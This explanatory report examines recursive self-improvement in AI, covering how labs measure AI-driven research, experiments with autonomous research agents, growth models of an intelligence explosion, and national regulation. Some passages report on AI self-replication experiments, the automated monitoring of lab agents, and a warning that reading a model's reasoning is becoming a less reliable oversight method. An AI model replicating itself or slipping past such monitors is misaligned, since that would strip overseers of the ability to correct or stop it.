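# Self-improving AI, separate national rules and rivalry between states

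## What recursive self-improvement is, and what separate rules would mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build the next generation. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, and it remained theory for about sixty years. By 2026, several of the companies that train the most capable AI models were pursuing some version of it. Governments therefore face the question of whether self-improving systems would need rules that are separate from general AI law and differ from country to country. They also face the question of whether rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, could lead to such systems. The answers depend a good deal on what counts as RSI, and the companies disagree about that.

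### How a frontier model comes about

Engineers at a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, first collect, filter and mix text, computer code, images and recordings. They then use this data to train a neural network, which is in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. In this stage, called pretraining, the network receives stretches of the data and predicts what follows. A training program compares each prediction with what actually followed and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. People choose the mix of data, the design and size of the network, and how much compute (computing power) to use.

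Reinforcement learning then turns this predictor into a system that can finish tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. People choose the tasks and decide what earns a good score. Staff then test the model's abilities and its capacity for harm. Managers decide whether to use it inside the company, which is called internal deployment, and whether to release it to the public.

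Much of a developer's work comes before that sequence, in finding out which data, designs and scoring methods work well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), researchers think of ideas, create tests, build systems that run experiments at scale, look for bugs and safety problems, and put the changes that worked into the training of the next model. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor, now do part of this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sorted its agents' activity into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Between January and August 2026, agents did more in every phase, but they still rarely did high-level planning. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to develop and deploy.

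### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this proviso.

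The early steps are hard to fault because they follow from the definition, but the explosion does not. Each machine may face a harder design problem than the one before it, in which case the series levels off. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010. His "proportionality thesis", which Cunningham (2026) quotes in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether anything like that holds for AI research is an empirical question, and Good offered no data on it.

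Good also described a different order of events from today's. He assumed that the ultraintelligent machine would come first and then improve itself, and he expected it to come from a better understanding of the human brain. Today's debate is about systems that fall short of his definition but already do part of the work on their successors. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools in a workflow that people direct.

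### One term, two definitions

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came after Good. The earliest example Cunningham gives is from 2007, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a "seed AI" that would understand and modify itself. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported a split over the term in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times. Some leading companies use it whenever AI feeds into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously.

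RSI has existed for years under the broad definition but does not yet exist under the narrow one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines RSI nearly as broadly, as an AI system taking part in modifying itself, retaining the changes, and using the revised system for further work and improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in the passage that Cunningham quotes, uses the narrow definition, reserving the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, with the caveat that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, a co-author of that essay, has since called the autonomous version "maximalist" RSI and the broader version, a compounding speedup in the productivity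 of the laboratories, "prosaic" RSI.

A single company can use both. When OpenAI announced its research milestone in early September 2026, it described RSI as AI helping to develop more capable AI that can contribute to further advances. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" (Lehane, 2026). He added that agents that do several days' worth of a researcher's work were "not recursive self-improvement".

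Critics suspect that the loose use of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) suits AI companies. An article in the Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, reports the complaint that firms present ordinary coding automation as RSI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" refers to, and discusses Anthropic's claims alongside its plan to sell shares to the public. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, which doesn't require a single program with an identity that rewrites its own code.

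*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a usable test for recursive self-improvement (RSI), which is that improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. AI doing a rising share of the work is not enough to pass. Suppose a model writes nine tenths of the code for its successor, and the successor answers medical questions better but is no better at AI research. This is automated AI research, but it isn't recursive. For RSI, the gain has to persist in the successor and make it better at producing the next model.

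A speedup in AI development can count as RSI even if people still direct the process. RSI is "fully autonomous" when no human directs the steps, even if people still supply the electricity. There is some evidence of a speedup with people in charge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though with substantial uncertainty about how much of the increase was due to AI.

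### A ladder of automation

The degree of human direction depends on which decisions AI has taken over. At the lowest level of automation, AI writes code and people decide what the code is for. Anthropic is the clearest example. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. Developers still have to check it line by line, according to Der Spiegel (2026), because the model too often invents something that does not work.

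At the next level, AI runs well-defined experiments under direction. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, creates variants of a model, alters their training and data, tests which variant does best and uses the results to pick what to try next. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that ASI-Evolve improved one component, the attention mechanism, by 0.97 points on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.34 for a human effort. One of its developers, Xu Weixian, says that humans always propose the initial purpose and the core ideas. OpenAI's "research intern" is at the same level. The company defines it as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its research, but uses the word to mean that Claude can complete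 most of a task from a high-level prompt, under supervision.

Choosing the research question is a different kind of work, because no automatic test can grade the choice immediately. An experiment reported in R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* came close to testing this. Researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of unpublished conference papers and six days to investigate them however they chose. The agents set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments, but they struggled to decide which hypothesis was worth a week of compute and to notice when an approach had failed. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but the agents failed on judgment rather than engineering, even though people had already chosen the main questions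 for them.

At the highest level, an AI trains and approves its successor. No public example exists. In a hypothetical case, a model would select the data, start the training run, read the test results and install the new model as the company's chief researcher, all without any employee's approval. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models builds the next, with less and less human involvement. He conceded that the process was not fully automated, and guessed that it might be by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

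In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the whole prospect "nonsense" because a system would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That is more than the top rung requires, since people could go on making chips for a research process that none of them directed. Bentley's objection is a better reason to doubt that such a loop would be fast than to doubt that it could exist.

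Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) introduce a different taxonomy of RSI-relevant activity in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research institute RAND. As they read the evidence, AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also find that companies do not report systematically on automation, so undisclosed systems might do either.

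Thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a scale of five levels in September 2026, in a preprint with the title *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) gives the levels:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. AI diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
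3. AI decides what the model learns next.
4. AI decides how the model adapts after deployment.
5. AI redesigns the improvement process itself.

This scale measures which parts of the improvement process the AI controls, not which decisions people have given up. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. The researchers graded 491 existing papers and put 5.9% of them, about 29, at Level 5, although sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem. A statute that used "Level 5" as its threshold might cover a few university prototypes and miss a company that ran Level 2 on an enormous scale.

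OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is harder to classify. The name suggests a system that picks its own questions. But Lehane says the aim is automated researchers working under human supervision, which would mean that people still approve any successor.

### What recursive self-improvement is not

When an AI system replicates itself, the copy has the same abilities as the original, so replication alone is not self-improvement. Researchers at Fudan University instructed one model from Meta and one from Alibaba to copy themselves, and gave them the tools to do it. Over ten trials, the Meta model succeeded 50% of the time and the Alibaba model 90%, according to News' *Chinese scientists demonstrate AI's self-replication capability* (2025), though the work had not yet been peer reviewed. Even without improving the system, replication may contribute to a loss of control,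 in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

An agent that edits its own tools or prompts comes closer. Gödel Agent, which a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara presented in 2024, could rewrite its entire codebase, including the code it used to develop improvements. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* reports that it outperformed human-designed agents in key areas, but its underlying language model stayed the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, in which "weak" RSI improves performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns, while "strong" RSI improves the ability to improve. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, the Chinese researchers add the condition that an improvement must outlast the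 single task and pass to successor systems. A chatbot that corrects its own answer does not meet this condition. An agent that saves a better toolkit is a borderline case that depends largely on whether its developers carry the toolkit over to the next model.

General AI and superintelligence are levels of ability, whereas RSI is a process. General AI can understand, learn and adapt much as people do, and superintelligence far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A company could build a general AI and keep people in charge of designing the next one. A system that is good at AI research but poor at much else could also improve its successors. The concepts are often discussed together because RSI might be a fast way to get from general AI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* describes an "explosive" transition as possible, particularly if systems can improve themselves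 across a wide range of capabilities without human direction.

### Two senses of "separate rules"

"Separate national rules" can mean rules for self-improving AI that are distinct from general AI law. A general law might regulate any powerful model by its uses or dangers, while a separate rule would regulate the self-improvement process itself, for instance by requiring a company to report when its models begin to direct the training of their successors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* rests on the view that RSI needs governance and oversight mechanisms of this sort. A law that used the broad definition of RSI would cover every developer whose programmers use a coding assistant, while one that used the narrow definition would cover no system known to exist.

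The phrase can also mean rules that differ between countries, with the United States, China and the European Union each writing their own. This sense is independent of the first. States could agree on one special rule for everybody, and Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* leans toward this. Its author, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, wants laws and norms worldwide that keep people in actual control of how AI develops its successors, but objects to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. Countries could also leave RSI to general laws that differ from one another. Lehane asks for something in between, with binding American rules for frontier models that include shared measures of progress toward RSI, and compatible standards abroad.

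If RSI is unusually dangerous, that may justify a special rule for it, but it doesn't justify different rules in different countries, and a danger that crosses borders is a reason for the rule to be the same everywhere. The case for national differences has to rest on something else, such as legal tradition, the state of a country's industry, or the fear of falling behind a rival. A government that expects another state to develop self-improving AI first may loosen its own rules, and so speed up the development it meant to restrain.

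## How much of AI research AI systems now do

A government has to rely mostly on what companies choose to publish to judge how close its own companies, let alone a rival's, are to self-improving AI. CSET describes this information as patchy and voluntary. According to Sarma and colleagues, developers do not systematically report the share of research they have automated, the compute they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of each model's improvement came from AI's ideas. The last of these would be especially useful because a developer could automate nearly all of its coding and still depend on people for every idea. Companies mainly publish measures of activity, such as lines of code and hours of agent time. Outside researchers have run their own tests, which give clearer results but cover a much smaller sample of work.

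### Code and agent hours

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because the software that attributes each line to Claude or another source misses some of Claude's lines, and because some of the remaining code was auto-generated rather than typed by a person. Executives who also include scripts and experimental code have estimated 90% or more.

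People at Anthropic evidently type very little code now, but the amount of code Claude writes is a weak guide to how much of the research it does, because a line written to an engineer's exact specification counts as much as one whose purpose Claude worked out itself. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

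In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) thought an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason for caution about the March poll too. METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which is a good reason to care about estimates of partial gains like these.

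OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running day and night for every person. The figure measures how long agents run, and it counts time spent on a dead end the same as time spent finding a serious bug. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead reported it as more than three days of research output for each day that the human researchers work.

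Until June, total agent runtime was below total human labor. Use is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew a lot over that period, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to agents.

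### Experiments with a fixed goal

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result. At each release, Anthropic asks the new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Comparisons between models are more reliable because they all start from the same code.

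In April 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious experiment on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap researchers could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of compute.

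The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, which is much more than writing code that people have specified. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale. The two people the agents beat worked for a week and put in perhaps 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can use a lot of compute to make progress on a fixed score than that they surpass those two people as researchers.

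### How long a task agents can finish

METR's time horizons are the most widely used outside measure of what agents can do without help. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs rather than how long the agent runs. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish or fail a 12-hour task in 40 minutes.

METR hired programmers and timed them to measure how long the tasks take people. One task, described by the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a tool for backtesting trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes human programmers about eight hours. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could only do tasks that take people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that take them around three hours. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that models can do rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus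 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and the doubling time has fallen from seven months to roughly four.

METR could only estimate that Mythos Preview's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is "at least" 16 hours. Measuring a horizon requires tasks on both sides of it, including enough long ones that the model mostly fails, and METR's current suite has too few of those. If a model passes most of the hardest tasks available, its true horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and a few lucky or unlucky runs would change the estimate a lot. METR therefore treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable until it has new tasks. This has made the field's best-known trend line hard to read just as systems approach multi-day work.

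The measure has other limits that longer tasks would not fix. Fifty percent is a low success rate for work that nobody checks. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, though the horizons are shorter. The tasks also come with a set goal, while much of research is working out what the goal should be. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much automation takes place in practice, and they propose more direct metrics. One is the capital share of spending on AI research. If agents were replacing researchers, a developer's spending should shift from salaries toward compute, which an outside auditor could in principle check.

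### Research under supervision

OpenAI bases its claim to have a "research intern" on its own measurements. For one of them, an AI classifier reviews researchers' sessions with agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. But a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

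The interventions limit what the claim means but do not refute it, since interns also take direction. OpenAI's definition of an intern extends to tasks of a few days, but its agents already needed frequent steering on tasks that would take a person one working day or less. The company also excluded sessions whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents fail more often in those sessions, which seems plausible, the published success rates are too high.

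In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task under supervision, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* starts the rise from 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5, where Claude would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human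 involvement.

I would not take a rise from 1% to 26% in half a year at face value.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders cannot inspect. The scale also has sharp steps, so if Claude could already do nearly half of a typical task unaided in February, a modest improvement would move many tasks past "most of a task" at about the same time. The percentage also does not show whether the tasks Claude leads are the ones that determine how good the next model is.

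About 30,000 of these agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and much of the monitoring of them is automated. According to Mint, a monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a person.

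### Open-ended questions

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

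In all of these moments, the researcher had chosen badly. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore seems fairly good at spotting a bad decision, but it rarely improves on a good one.

The most direct outside test is the "shadow evaluation" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It used unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the findings, and the papers' authors graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission. Most earlier tests had one of two problems. Benchmarks with an automatic score don't test the choice of what to investigate. Blind peer review does, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied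 that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones accepted.

One of the two papers was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the tabular data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. The researchers gave each agent a virtual machine, web access, $3,000 in credits for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The agents had five days, and got a sixth when their first submissions fell short of their own standard.

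The agents debugged rented machines and compiled complete papers, and people had to fix only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who also found the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject".

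The agents' trouble began when their first ideas failed. The agent on the personas paper had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, each based on small tests, and then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while there was still time to fix them. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims but never started over, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also ignored the page limit, and the conference could have rejected both papers unread for that alone.

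Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented data to get a better result, though seven of the eleven collaborators had expected cherry-picking or something like it.

The researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, to check whether the software around the model had caused the poor results. The Claude agent had spent too little of its budget, but this agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days. It found a realistic dataset, which the Claude agent had mostly failed to do, but again ran underpowered experiments and made no novel contribution.

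The sample was small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for the view that self-improvement will not soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and interpretation. The team published the reviews and other records so that others could check the work, although some logs remain private because one of the papers is not yet public. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The experiment gives no direct evidence about the more capable models released since.

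A deeper objection is that AI progress may not depend much on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents with poor judgment could still do most of the work that improves the next model, as long as a few people with good judgment keep choosing the problems.

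### What no developer has shown

Anthropic and OpenAI both deny having reached fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, which fits RAND's finding that no disclosed system designs its own successors. These denials are fairly credible because both companies have reasons to advertise their progress. But they cover only what the two companies have measured and disclosed, and are little evidence about developers that publish no comparable information.

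The closest public case to one model building another came in July 2026, when OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document for the release does not mention this contribution. Even if Sol did save that time, helping to train a smaller model is different from designing a more capable one. No developer has published a case in which it traces a new model's greater skill at AI research to ideas from the previous model, which would be the clearest evidence of a recursive loop.

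### Targets and forecasts

OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and the company can influence whether it meets that target, partly by deciding what counts. It set the September 2026 goal for the research intern a year in advance, then reported that it had met the goal by its own measurements. If the 2028 system is to set its own research questions, as Kahn assumes, it would have to do what the agents in the shadow evaluations could not. Otherwise, it might only need to do longer tasks more reliably.

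Anthropic extrapolates from METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. If the trend holds, AI could by some point in 2026 do tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. The forecast concerns the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, so it could come true while AI remains poor at choosing what to work on. It will also be hard to check unless METR gets longer tasks. Anthropic gives no date for full recursive self-improvement. It thinks the evidence points to a period in which AI does most of the work while people set directions and judge results, and it considers a stall unlikely. But it acknowledges that more compute and data might not give AI the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

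Forecasts of explosive progress, such as the one Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. The collaborators on the shadow evaluations were less sure. Before seeing any results, twelve of them gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept", and they had little confidence in their predictions. They were right to doubt the agents' judgment but badly underestimated the agents' engineering ability, which suggests that even specialists can misjudge what current systems can do, let alone what systems will be able to do in 2028.

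These dates also depend on whether developers choose to continue. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely and will slow or stop development if it cannot sufficiently safeguard its systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that people's ability to monitor the models will increasingly limit progress. In an essay that Kahn reports on, Pachocki writes that one of the main monitoring methods, reading the reasoning steps a model writes out as it works, is becoming less reliable. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, but he also sees a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, namely that people will need them for defense.

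## Whether AI-driven research would speed itself up

AI could do most of the work of research without greatly shortening the time it takes to develop the next model. Even if it did shorten that time, the model after that would not necessarily be developed faster still.

### Why a faster part may barely speed up the whole

Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 3% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the project runs 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only raise this to 1.43. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. To double the project's pace, AI would have to instantly do the work that used to take half of the time.

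AI helps much more with some parts of the other 70% than with others. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, it could be a while before an AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming a fixed mix of work. When coding takes less time, researchers try ideas they would otherwise have skipped, and managers move people to whatever is now slowest. AI can also learn to do more of the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a growth model that separates gains in efficiency, which give a developer more AI research per unit of compute, from gains in capability, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. In the coding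 example, efficiency gains alone cannot speed up research by more than a factor of 1.43, but capability gains can, because they reduce the 70% of the work left to people.

### A model of the feedback

Let A be software efficiency. If a new training method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, A doubles. Let E be research effort. The model is then

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

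The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. The economist Charles Jones used an equation of this form for innovation in general in 1995, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

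While people do the research, E rises only when a company hires more of them or buys more equipment. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles. Replacing E with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. This ratio, called r, is the returns to research effort, or the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

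With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if r = 1.2, and 1.23 times as long if r = 0.7. The table starts from a common estimate that efficiency has tripled every year in recent years, which means it has doubled about every 7.6 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months at r = 1.2 | Months at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Second | 6.6 | 9.3 |
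| Fifth | 4.4 | 17 |
| Tenth | 2.2 | 49 |
| All ten together | 44 | 229 |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 76 months. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years, though real software would reach some limit first. Even five years is slower than the word "explosion" suggests. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the doubling time would change about half as much from one doubling to the next.

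The speed depends just as much on where the process starts. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses separate parameters for the initial speedup when a company first deploys fully automated research and for how far software is from its limits. If, for illustration, automation made research ten times faster on the first day, ten doublings of efficiency would take about four months at r = 1.2 and 23 months at r = 0.7. At r = 0.7 the feedback fades the whole time, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in under two years, which a government would miss if it only asked whether r exceeds 1.

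### How large r is

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2025 that automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion, one that needs no additional chips. Their argument depends on a quantity called r, which nobody can observe directly. But if progress has been fairly steady, r is approximately the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research inputs each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1, the value at which growth neither accelerates nor slows.

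Small changes in the data therefore change the answer. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers pretraining only. Cunningham and colleagues also cite yearly gains of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of making a model, and of 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale. If research inputs triple each year in every case, these figures give an r of about 1.1, 2.1 and 0.8. The inputs are uncertain too, because companies don't publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running their own agents. Ege Erdil and colleagues surveyed the evidence in 2024 and found it mixed, but concluded that returns high enough for an explosion are possible.

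### Whether compute would hold research back

The model so far omits a major constraint on research, which is the number of experiments that the available chips can run. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of AI researchers doesn't double the number of experiments. This matters little if thinking can replace experiments, since a larger team can design each test more carefully or learn the same thing from a smaller test. Otherwise, the extra researchers end up waiting for chips.

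*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how easily compute and labor can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, then the two can substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and r > 1 is enough for explosive growth. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

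The estimate of σ was 2.58 using raw compute, so compute and labor looked highly substitutable. But as models grow, a test at close to full size needs more compute, and the price of such a test has risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. If so, an explosion on fixed compute would require improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

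The data can't show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The exact ratio matters little if it stayed constant. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

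AI could also weaken the bottleneck by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. A team that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size can do a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better at this than people are. If it were better and kept improving, the bottleneck would continue to weaken.

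A shortage of compute could also limit training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year at large scale and 1.5 times a year at small scale. Some improvements may therefore help only in larger training runs. If so, an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would eventually find methods it could not use. But developers may have found large-scale methods because they were building larger models and had little reason to look for others. Nobody knows what they would have found with the same effort and no new chips.

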